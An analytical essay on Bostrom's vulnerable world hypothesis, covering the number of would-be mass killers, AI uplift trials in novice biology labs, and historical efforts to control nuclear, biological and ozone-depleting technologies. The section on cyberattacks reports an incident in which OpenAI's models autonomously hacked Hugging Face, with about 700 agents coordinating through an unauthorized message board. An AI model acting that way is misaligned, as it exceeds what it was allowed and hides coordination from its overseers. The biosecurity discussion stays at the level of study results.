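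The cause he has in mind is interdependence. If a system needs all of its parts and they fail independently, the chance that it fails is one minus the product of the chances that each part survives. With ten parts that each have a 1 percent chance of failing, that is about 10 percent, and with fifty it is about 39 percent. A traditional family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from neighbors if something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialized computer chips, internet access and programs that run on distant servers. Other farms depend on the same things, so they can all fail together. If the servers go down, a farmer may be unable to run the irrigation or check what feed is in stock.

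Manheim hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He lists assumptions that must all hold for the hypothesis to be true. New technology must keep favoring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport. Economic growth must not produce so much abundance that resilience becomes cheap. Some weaknesses must remain hard to find in advance.

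He admits that computer networks seem to be a counterexample, since individual machines fail all the time and the networks keep running. He answers that engineers designed them to survive the faults they expected, which does not protect against faults that nobody expected. His simple formula also leaves out repair and substitution. A farmer whose irrigation computer fails may lose a harvest, but can often find another way to water the next one. For many local failures to add up to the collapse of civilization, they would have to spread faster than people can improvise, and the farm examples don't show that.

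Manheim regards a fragile world as one kind of vulnerable world. Bostrom's exact statement of the hypothesis probably covers this case, since it refers to a set of capabilities rather than one invention. Of the four types, a fragile world is closest to Type-2b, because many separate firms cut costs and each slightly weakens the whole system. But no one does anything that most people would condemn or that police would think to stop, and the firms may not know they are doing harm.

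## Estimates of destructive people and easy weapons

People who would destroy a city are very rare, unlike the cost-cutting firms in Manheim's fragile world. An easy weapon creates a Type-1 vulnerability only if enough of these people exist and can get it. Bostrom gives only one estimate of their number, and he cites no data for it. He thinks it plausible that "more than one person in a million" belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter.

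### One person in a million

In a world of 8.2 billion people, one in a million is 8,200 people. Bostrom says that civilization could not endure if each of them destroyed a city. To reach his threshold through deaths alone, they would have to kill 1.23 billion people, or 150,000 each, which is about how many the Hiroshima bomb is usually estimated to have killed by the end of 1945.

If the true share is one in a hundred million, there are only 82 such people, and each would have to kill 15 million. The table gives the number of attackers it would take with weapons of different power, assuming that everyone in the residual has the weapon, uses it once and succeeds.

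| Average deaths per attack | Attackers needed | One in a million (8,200 people) | One in ten million (820 people) | One in a hundred million (82 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,300 | Too few | Too few | Too few |
| 1 million | 1,230 | Enough | Too few | Too few |
| 10 million | 123 | Enough | Enough | Too few |
| 100 million | 13 | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| 1 billion | 2 | Enough | Enough | Enough |

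The size of the residual matters most for weapons that destroy one city at a time, as in the easy nukes scenario, where a few hundred attackers might be enough. A residual of 8,200 would be large enough even if nineteen out of twenty attempts failed. A residual of 82 would be too small unless losing 82 great cities was enough to halve the world's output for a decade.

These figures describe the residual at one moment. Ćirković warns against treating it as a fixed group, because people enter and leave it, as they do the richest 1 percent. If 8,200 people were in this state of mind at any time and stayed in it for an average of two years, about 82,000 would pass through it in twenty years. A weapon that stayed available for decades would have more users than a count at one moment suggests.

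A more serious problem is that one figure covers very different acts. Someone who would bomb an enemy's capital may refuse to release a pathogen that could also kill his own people. Suppose the number of willing people fell tenfold each time the deaths per attack rose tenfold. A world with 820 people willing to kill a million each would then have 82 willing to kill ten million and eight willing to kill a hundred million. The total would stay at about 820 million deaths, below the threshold, however powerful the weapon became. If people behave like this, the table is too pessimistic about the most destructive weapons.

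Bostrom accepts the general point when he says that the set of people willing to use nuclear weapons is "surely much smaller" than the set of malicious hackers. But he leaves it out of his calculation of Type-1 risk. Reluctance to use more destructive weapons might not do much to restrain people who act from delusion or don't understand how far a pathogen would spread.

### Why halving the group would help so little

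Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would more plausibly reduce the danger from them by 5 or 10 percent than by half. He explains his reasoning in words, but it can be expressed with a little algebra.

Suppose that a new technology would take M attackers to devastate civilization and that N people are willing to attack. Nobody knows M before the technology arrives. Bostrom suggests spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that M is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000. If M can be anything from 1 to N, the chance that it is no greater than some number n is ln n / ln N. Halving the group prevents disaster only if M lies between N/2 and N, and the chance of that is

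1 − ln(N/2) / ln N = ln 2 / ln N.

For N = 8,200 this is 0.693 / 9.01, or about 8 percent. Counting halvings gives the same result. Thirteen halvings reduce 8,200 people to one, and each removes a thirteenth of the original risk. A group of about a thousand takes ten halvings and a group of about a million twenty, so Bostrom's range of 5 to 10 percent fits any group between those sizes.

By the same formula, if Bostrom's guess of one in a million were a hundred times too high, the group would shrink from 8,200 people to 82, but the risk from a new Type-1 technology would fall by only about half.

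All of this depends on the assumption about M, which Bostrom introduces with "arguably". This assumption makes a technology that lets ten people ruin the world as likely as one that requires thousands. If M were instead equally likely to be any whole number up to 8,200, halving the group would halve the risk.

Bostrom's own illustration also gives a different answer from the formula. He imagines a technology that makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, and says it may be about equally likely to allow a million deaths, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or the death of everyone. At most 1,230 attackers would need such a technology to devastate civilization, so cutting the group from 8,200 to 4,100 would make no difference. Below 1,230, each further halving would remove about a tenth of the probability. If anything, this strengthens his conclusion that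 changing people's motives is a weak defense, but it shows that 5 to 10 percent is a rough figure.

### When only trained people have access

The risk is lower if a weapon takes expert skill. Suppose one attacker is enough to devastate civilization, but only 100,000 people in the world have the training and equipment. If one in a million people would attack, the expected number of attackers among them is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5 percent. If one in a hundred million would, the chance is 0.1 percent.

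Halving the share of dangerous people now nearly halves the risk, from 9.5 to 4.9 percent. This agrees with Bostrom's view that a new black-ball technology might need specialists for its first few years, and that screening applicants to certain laboratories more closely could "make a meaningful dent" in the risk during that time. If the technology then became easy enough for ten million people to use, the expected number of attackers would be ten and an attack would be almost certain. For weapons this destructive, the number of capable people matters at least as much as the share who are dangerous.

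The calculation assumes that specialists are as likely as anyone else to belong to the residual. Years of training and a steady job may make them less likely to belong to it, but a specialist with a grievance already has the means. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them. Bostrom notes that laboratories have since paid more attention to controlling access.

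Attackers whose weapon takes a team must also find collaborators. In Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, five people work together for a year. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, a city of ten million would contain about ten members, who could not safely advertise for each other. A team would be more likely to form around a leader who persuades followers, or who employs people without telling them what the work is for. The number of existing members is therefore a poor guide to how many such teams could form.

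### Secrets and the unilateralist's curse

A dangerous method can also reach more people because somebody reveals it. If n people know a secret and each has an independent chance p of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 95 percent. Halving p to 0.005 lowers it only to 78 percent. At p = 0.01, the chance reaches one half with 69 people.

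The formula overstates the danger if people's choices depend on each other. Suppose there is an even chance that the 300 share a firm culture of secrecy and none will talk. Otherwise, each has a 2 percent chance of talking. The average chance per person is still 1 percent, but the chance of a leak falls from 95 to 50 percent, which is still too high for a method that could end civilization.

Careful, well-meaning people can also reveal a secret. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people share the same goals but judge an action differently because of random errors in their evidence or reasoning. If any one of them can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

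Suppose that publishing a discovery would do one unit of net harm. Five scientists independently estimate the effect, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. If any of them can publish alone, the chance of publication is 58 percent, and with ten scientists it is 82 percent. If three of the five had to agree, it would be 3 percent. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016) argues that people in this position should not simply act on their own judgment.

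*The Progressive* magazine published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few experts put topics off limits helped the nuclear establishment avoid scrutiny. Bostrom cites this as the kind of belief that might lead someone to publish the secret of easy nukes. Screening scientists for violent intentions would not have caught Morland, who thought he was acting for the public good. His readers still could not build a bomb, because they had no way to get fissile material.

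### What real attackers have tried to do

Bostrom gives two examples of groups that sought weapons of mass destruction, Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, and neither came close to devastating civilization. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Aum released sarin, a nerve gas, on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Its biological program is not known to have killed anyone. Al-Qaeda never carried out a nuclear or biological attack. Its deadliest operation, the airliner hijackings of 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, about one four-hundred-thousandth of the number of deaths in Bostrom's threshold. He calls even attacks of that size insignificantly small by the standards of his article.

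Few groups have tried to cause this kind of destruction, either because few want to, because the weapons are too hard to make, or because the authorities stop them early. If the main reason is a lack of motive, the record is reassuring about a future in which weapons are easier to make, but if it is difficulty, the record is almost no guide to that future. Aum and Al-Qaeda are evidence for difficulty, since both had the motive and tried. They don't show how many other groups gave up the idea before starting or never had it.

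Neither group clearly belongs to the apocalyptic residual in the strictest sense. Al-Qaeda had political aims that required most Muslims to survive, and Aum taught that its followers would live through a coming apocalypse. Either might have destroyed a city, which is enough for the easy nukes scenario. It is less certain that either would knowingly have released a pathogen that could kill most of humanity, including its own members. Ćirković complains that Bostrom pays little attention to who is in the residual, and wants researchers to ask which experiences put people there. He proposes life under totalitarianism as an important one, but his main example is a fictional character, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, and he doesn't offer a better estimate of the residual's size.

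Hackers are perhaps the best evidence of what people do when causing harm becomes easy. Bostrom points out that their motives resemble those in his easy nukes story. Some have disabled a city's vital services to extort money, while others seem to act from political ideology or curiosity. This shows that some people will use easy means of harm, but it is weak evidence about mass murder, because a hacker can collect a ransom from far away without killing anyone or risking his own life.

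Another comparison comes from the Cold War. Bostrom cites the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who says that authority to launch American nuclear weapons extended several rungs down the chain of command. More officers still had the physical ability to launch them, and none did. When something has not happened in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb takes 3/n as the highest plausible rate. If a thousand officers had this ability for forty years, the record covers 40,000 person-years and is compatible with a rate of up to 75 per million people per year, so it couldn't show that Bostrom's figure of one in a million is too high. The comparison is also limited because the armed forces selected and supervised these officers, and many of them could not have acted alone.

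### Whether AI lowers the skill barrier

If difficulty has stopped groups like Aum, anything that makes the work easier makes them more likely to succeed. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do very well on written tests of biology. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

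The models also help beginners do well on such tests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts using only the internet also did four of the sets, and the novices with language models beat them on three. The models often did better on their own, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the best answers out of them.

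Laboratory work also takes practical skill, which these tests don't measure. Before 2026, published studies of hands-on work either had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 participants the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

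Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were modeled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but they got no technical instruction and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

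The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance easily explains. People with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended almost every session, the gap was significant. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

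Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. Hong and colleagues report that the success rates forecast in this companion study were 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

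Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, but only weak evidence that they had none.

The internet group's results also matter for the Type-1 argument. Five people with almost no experience completed the central tasks in about 156 hours of work without AI, and more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. A determined group would have years rather than the study's eight weeks. But the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process. They warn that their results don't show that participants could set up a laboratory or complete a full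 project by themselves.

The estimated 1.4-fold increase in the chance of success would matter most while few people can do such work. If the expected number of successful attackers is well below one, the increase raises the risk by almost the same factor. If thousands of attackers could already succeed, it would hardly change the outcome, because at least one would almost certainly succeed anyway. However, almost all the public evidence from hands-on trials concerns beginners. Trained biologists have fewer steps left to learn, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with them.

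### Bad advice or unskilled hands

AI may have helped so little in the trial because the work required tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and can't easily learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because videos can show manual techniques. If tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, the barrier might remain even as chatbots improve.

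Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that poor advice was also to blame. With colleagues at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to make a choice on the computer before starting the practical work. The original study recorded 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but only 12 finished the task, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

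But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people who requested materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. Of the 48 who failed, 31 had gone wrong before their practical skill could make a difference.

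Rodriguez and colleagues say that AI models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find a larger effect. The 41 percent may be too high an estimate of everyone's practical skill, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Testing new models on the old questions doesn't show what beginners would do with better answers. Nobody seems to have published a full laboratory trial with 2026 models.

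Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor safeguard because the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The team's claim rests on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so it is expert judgment rather than a measurement. The high success rate in growing cells supports the claim for one basic skill, but the low success rate for the central tasks as a whole is a reason not to read too much into that result.

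Automation could make the dispute about hands-on skill less important. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and run the instruments. Turner thinks such laboratories can reduce the expertise their users need. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked its supplies and fixed some equipment failures, and its demonstrations involved no cells or animals. Its developers did not test whether it would let novices do dangerous work. The owner of an automated laboratory can also refuse a request, while someone who has learned the skills can use them elsewhere.

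Violent groups are already trying to use AI. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group in Nigeria, whose militants used chatbots from five companies for propaganda, combat operations and work on explosives. This doesn't show how much the chatbots increased the damage they did, and explosives of this kind are far less destructive than a black ball.

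### Cyberattacks and the number of attackers

Hacking requires no laboratory work, so good advice gets an attacker much further than it does in biology. AI can also do the hacking itself. The Irish Times describes the alarm in 2026 over the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and an incident that July in which OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part, coordinating through an unauthorized message board.

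The calculation of 8,200 attackers assumes that each person strikes once. Someone directing hundreds of capable agents might strike hundreds of times, so a much smaller residual could do the same damage. Estimates of how many people have destructive motives also can't measure the danger of attacks that no human wanted, such as the Hugging Face attack.

Cyberattacks have not yet done nearly enough damage to count as a Type-1 vulnerability, and Bostrom describes them as dramatically less destructive than nuclear attacks. In the table's terms, they involve many attackers but very few deaths per attack. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, one of Zhang's co-authors, told The Irish Times that he anticipates a similar moment of alarm over AI and biology, and potentially a "societal-scale bioweapon incident" within a year. He gave no probability. The laboratory evidence does not yet support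 a confident forecast either way, because the only large trial tested beginners using models that are now more than a year old.

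## Historical cases of controlling dangerous technology

No invention has yet let any determined person destroy a city, so there is no historical case of a Type-1 vulnerability. But scientists and governments have several times tried to control a technology after seeing that it could do enormous harm, and these attempts are the best evidence of how well the world copes with dangerous technology in the semi-anarchic default condition.

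### Secrecy over nuclear fission

The easy nukes scenario draws on a real campaign by Szilard. In 1934 he patented the chain reaction in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. According to *New report* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015), it is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or interest the military in it, and the patent did neither.

In 1935 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart describes the proposal in *Scientists with a secret*, drawing on letters, telegrams and interviews. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. Szilard expected many people to think action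 premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

Chemists in Germany discovered uranium fission in December 1938. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) points out that only two people had thought of the chain reaction in the previous six years. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it within about a week of the news of fission.

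Szilard, by then in New York, asked Fermi to keep quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In March 1939 their group at Columbia University found that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Fermi believed that scientists had a moral duty to publish, but he gave way to the majority and asked the journal to hold the paper. Leading British physicists supported withholding publication, and Niels Bohr went along with it.

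Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to join the pact. They thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that everyone would keep the agreement. They also wanted to publish first, because they needed money for research on nuclear power. A mistaken press release had persuaded them that the main result was already public in America. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. Weart says that the paper set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

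The campaign's early failure fits Bostrom's view that one refusal is enough to defeat an effort at secrecy, but the campaign resumed in 1940 and went much better. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back one that predicted plutonium. Fermi, under protest, kept secret his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of.

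In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published a discovery that was a step toward making plutonium, without seeing its connection to bombs. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission. The government had declined to do anything, but within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on the subject.

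Secrecy about American nuclear research slowed the spread of the bomb but did not prevent it. Ord reports that Soviet scientists guessed what was happening when the names of well-known American physicists disappeared from the journals. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet project one to two years of work. The bombing of Hiroshima then showed that a bomb was feasible, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The delay was useful because each country still needed a vast industrial project to build a bomb. It would be much less useful if the secret were a recipe that anyone could follow.

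### The Baruch Plan

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb wanted an international body to control atomic energy, as Bertrand Russell did. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer among its advisers, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous stage of production. Any country caught doing such work itself would reveal that it intended to build weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the plan depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

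Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan, added punishments that no country could veto. As Williams (2005) recounts, he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors while its rival had a monopoly. A few days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban and destroy the bombs before settling the controls, which would have required the United States to give up its monopoly before anyone had inspected the Soviet Union.

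The talks on the Baruch Plan had failed by the end of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", because the American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. They think the American administration had given up real hope by mid-1946. Diplomats kept negotiating until the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, according to the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan*. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

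Of the historical cases, this one best supports Bostrom's doubts about global governance. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger plain, and the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe argue, in a passage reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, that governments take radical proposals seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics seems to be in crisis. Both conditions held in 1946, but the same crisis was making enemies of the United States and the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

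### Arsenals and non-proliferation

The arms race that Baruch had feared followed, and Bostrom estimates that the world has spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *Cold War to Code War* that the SALT agreements of the 1970s did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but prepared the way for later treaties. The world now has roughly 12,000 warheads, more than 80 percent below the 1986 peak of about 70,000. Most of the cuts came after the Soviet Union collapsed and the rivalry eased.

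Governments did better at limiting the number of nuclear states. Five countries tested a bomb between 1945 and 1964: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have one by the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, other members promised to accept inspections and not to build nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no terrorist group seems ever to have had one.

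Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons, a matter of vital security, without a world government. This is evidence against the most pessimistic views of treaties. But the governments had two advantages. The superpowers protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, which therefore had less need for nuclear weapons of their own. And making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large plants and rare materials, which inspectors can look for.

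### How much luck the Cold War took

The control of nuclear weapons looks less successful if the superpowers avoided war largely by chance. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies the failure of deterrence, argues that even a very rough estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war would help. People could accept a risk of one in a hundred million, about the same as that of an extinction-level asteroid impact. At 1 percent a year, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war.

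Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers' chance of avoiding nuclear war was below 50 percent. The estimate comes from Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013), which assigns a starting probability to each route to war and then revises it in light of what happened. For the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Lundgren averaged two insiders' views of the chance of nuclear war. Kennedy had put it between one in three and one in two, and his adviser McGeorge Bundy had put it at 1 percent, for an average of 21.3 percent. Lundgren assumed that war would have required a major attack, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of such attacks would have led to nuclear war. Because no such attack took place, his estimate for the crisis fell to 11.5 percent, and then to 7.5 percent once he counted other crises that had also passed without a major attack.

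False alarms and accidents contributed more to Lundgren's total. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the warning center, told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he had no hard evidence and the rules required him to treat it as real. The satellite sensors had mistaken sunlight for missile launches. Lundgren counted this as the only time the system mistook a mishap for an attack, and he estimated the Cold War risk of nuclear war by mishap at 34.9 percent. Someone who considers Petrov a part of the system that worked can exclude the incident, which lowers the estimate to 14.6 percent.

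Lundgren gave two estimates of the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War. The first, 44.3 percent, counts only crises and mishaps that occurred, and leaves about a 56 percent chance of avoiding war. The second, 60.9 percent, also counts dangers that could easily have arisen but didn't, such as a Soviet invasion of Western Europe or a major crisis in the tense early 1980s. Bostrom's figure of "below 50 per cent" for the chance of avoiding war is correct only under the second estimate.

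The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk of nuclear war was always very low. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make the consequences of war so obvious that even reckless leaders avoid it. Mueller thought the weapons mattered less, because leaders who remembered the Second World War had no wish to fight another. On either view, nuclear crises ended peacefully because leaders were cautious, and luck played little part.

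Lundgren's numbers can't settle this dispute, because he had to guess the most important ones. He assumed, for example, an 80 percent chance of war if nobody had recognized a 1979 computer exercise as a false alarm. Halving or doubling all ten of his main assumptions gave values from 16.4 to 94.7 percent for the larger total. Even 16.4 percent is not very low, but Waltz could reply that some of the guesses were ten times too high, a possibility Lundgren did not test.

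A nuclear war might also have fallen short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Lundgren considered a war that killed 300 million people, about 8 percent of his figure for the average world population during the Cold War. If a nuclear winter followed, with smoke blocking the sun and harvests failing, he supposed three billion might die.

### What survival can show

The obvious evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low is that none happened. Some people call this evidence weak, since nobody would be here to record a war if one had happened. That objection is valid for a war that kills everyone, but much less convincing for a war with many survivors.

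Suppose someone gives even odds to a total Cold War risk of 1 percent and a risk of 60 percent. The absence of war is about 2.5 times as likely if the risk was 1 percent, so the probability of the lower estimate should rise from 50 to 71 percent. But if a war would have killed everyone, anyone alive afterward would necessarily observe that no war had occurred, so the probability stays at 50 percent.

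Between these extremes, one can compare the number of people who would be around to look back in each case. If a war would have killed 80 percent of humanity, as in Lundgren's worst case, the probability of the optimistic view rises to 56 percent. If it would have killed 15 percent, Bostrom's threshold, it rises to 69 percent, almost as far as with no correction. (This leaves out children whom the dead would have had.)

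Some philosophers would leave the probability at 71 percent. They argue that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more people exist, and that adjustment exactly cancels the correction.

Survival so far is also strong evidence against very high estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, an online comparison of published figures, includes one range that reaches 7 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of a war within 70 years would be over 99 percent. Even if a war killed 80 percent of people, only about one in 33 of those alive at the end, counted across the possible outcomes, would have seen no war. An annual risk of 1 or 2 percent fits the record much better. On that estimate, the default condition has left a serious danger in place for generations, but nuclear weapons have not made devastation extremely likely within a few years.

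### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but the convention has no inspectors to check compliance.

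The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons program soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and hid much of it in Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to do civilian medical research. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that it had employed tens of thousands of people and made smallpox into a weapon.

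One of the treaty's three official sponsors had therefore broken it on a huge scale for almost twenty years, and even a fatal leak did not reveal the violation. Governments later spent several years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. Biology is harder to inspect than uranium enrichment because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much of the same equipment.

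The Biological Weapons Convention may have done some good, since most members seem to have no biological weapons program. But their restraint is weak evidence of successful control if most governments thought the weapons were of little use. Bostrom wants governments to strengthen the treaty and maintain the taboo on these weapons.

### The Montreal Protocol

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science for years. In May 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

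In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end the use of CFCs, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help with the cost. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol, and countries have since eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals they agreed to control. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

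Enforcement of the CFC ban also worked. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell within a few years.

Ozone depletion had the structure of a Type-2b vulnerability, because a great many people each did slight damage, and states solved the problem without a world government. Bostrom acknowledges this success in a note but contrasts it with global warming, where he finds that the world's efforts do not inspire confidence.

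### The argument from timing

Bostrom doubts that the world can wait until a particular black ball appears before building stronger global governance, and his main example is nuclear disarmament. Both superpowers accepted that the threat was real. Getting rid of most of their weapons would have reduced it and saved a great deal of money, but decades of effort brought only limited cuts.

Bostrom calls the optimistic argument that governments would have acted if the risk had been higher "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". A more dangerous technology might frighten governments into cooperating, but it might also give them more to gain by cheating or refusing to sign an agreement.

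Even willing governments need time to reach an agreement. Someone has to explain why it is necessary and answer objections, and then diplomats have to settle the terms and set up institutions to carry them out. Countries that hold out can delay this for decades, and one government may change its mind by the time another is ready to join.

Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result that a blogger turns into a recipe for mass destruction, which could leave only hours or days to respond. He adds that the time available could be negative, because people may deny the danger until it is too late, or because explaining it would spread the dangerous knowledge. Szilard had that problem when he tried to persuade colleagues to keep quiet. A single dominant power could act faster, but Bostrom points out that a world with such a power already has a weak form of global governance.

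The historical cases agree with him about how slow agreements are.

| Effort | Starting point | Agreement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy over fission | News of fission, January 1939 | American journals, June 1940 | 17 months |
| International control of atomic energy | Hiroshima, August 1945 | None | Talks failed within 17 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Hiroshima, August 1945 | July 1968 | 23 years |
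| Biological Weapons Convention | Ban on use in war, June 1925 | April 1972 | 47 years |
| Montreal Protocol | Molina and Rowland's warning, June 1974 | September 1987 | 13 years |

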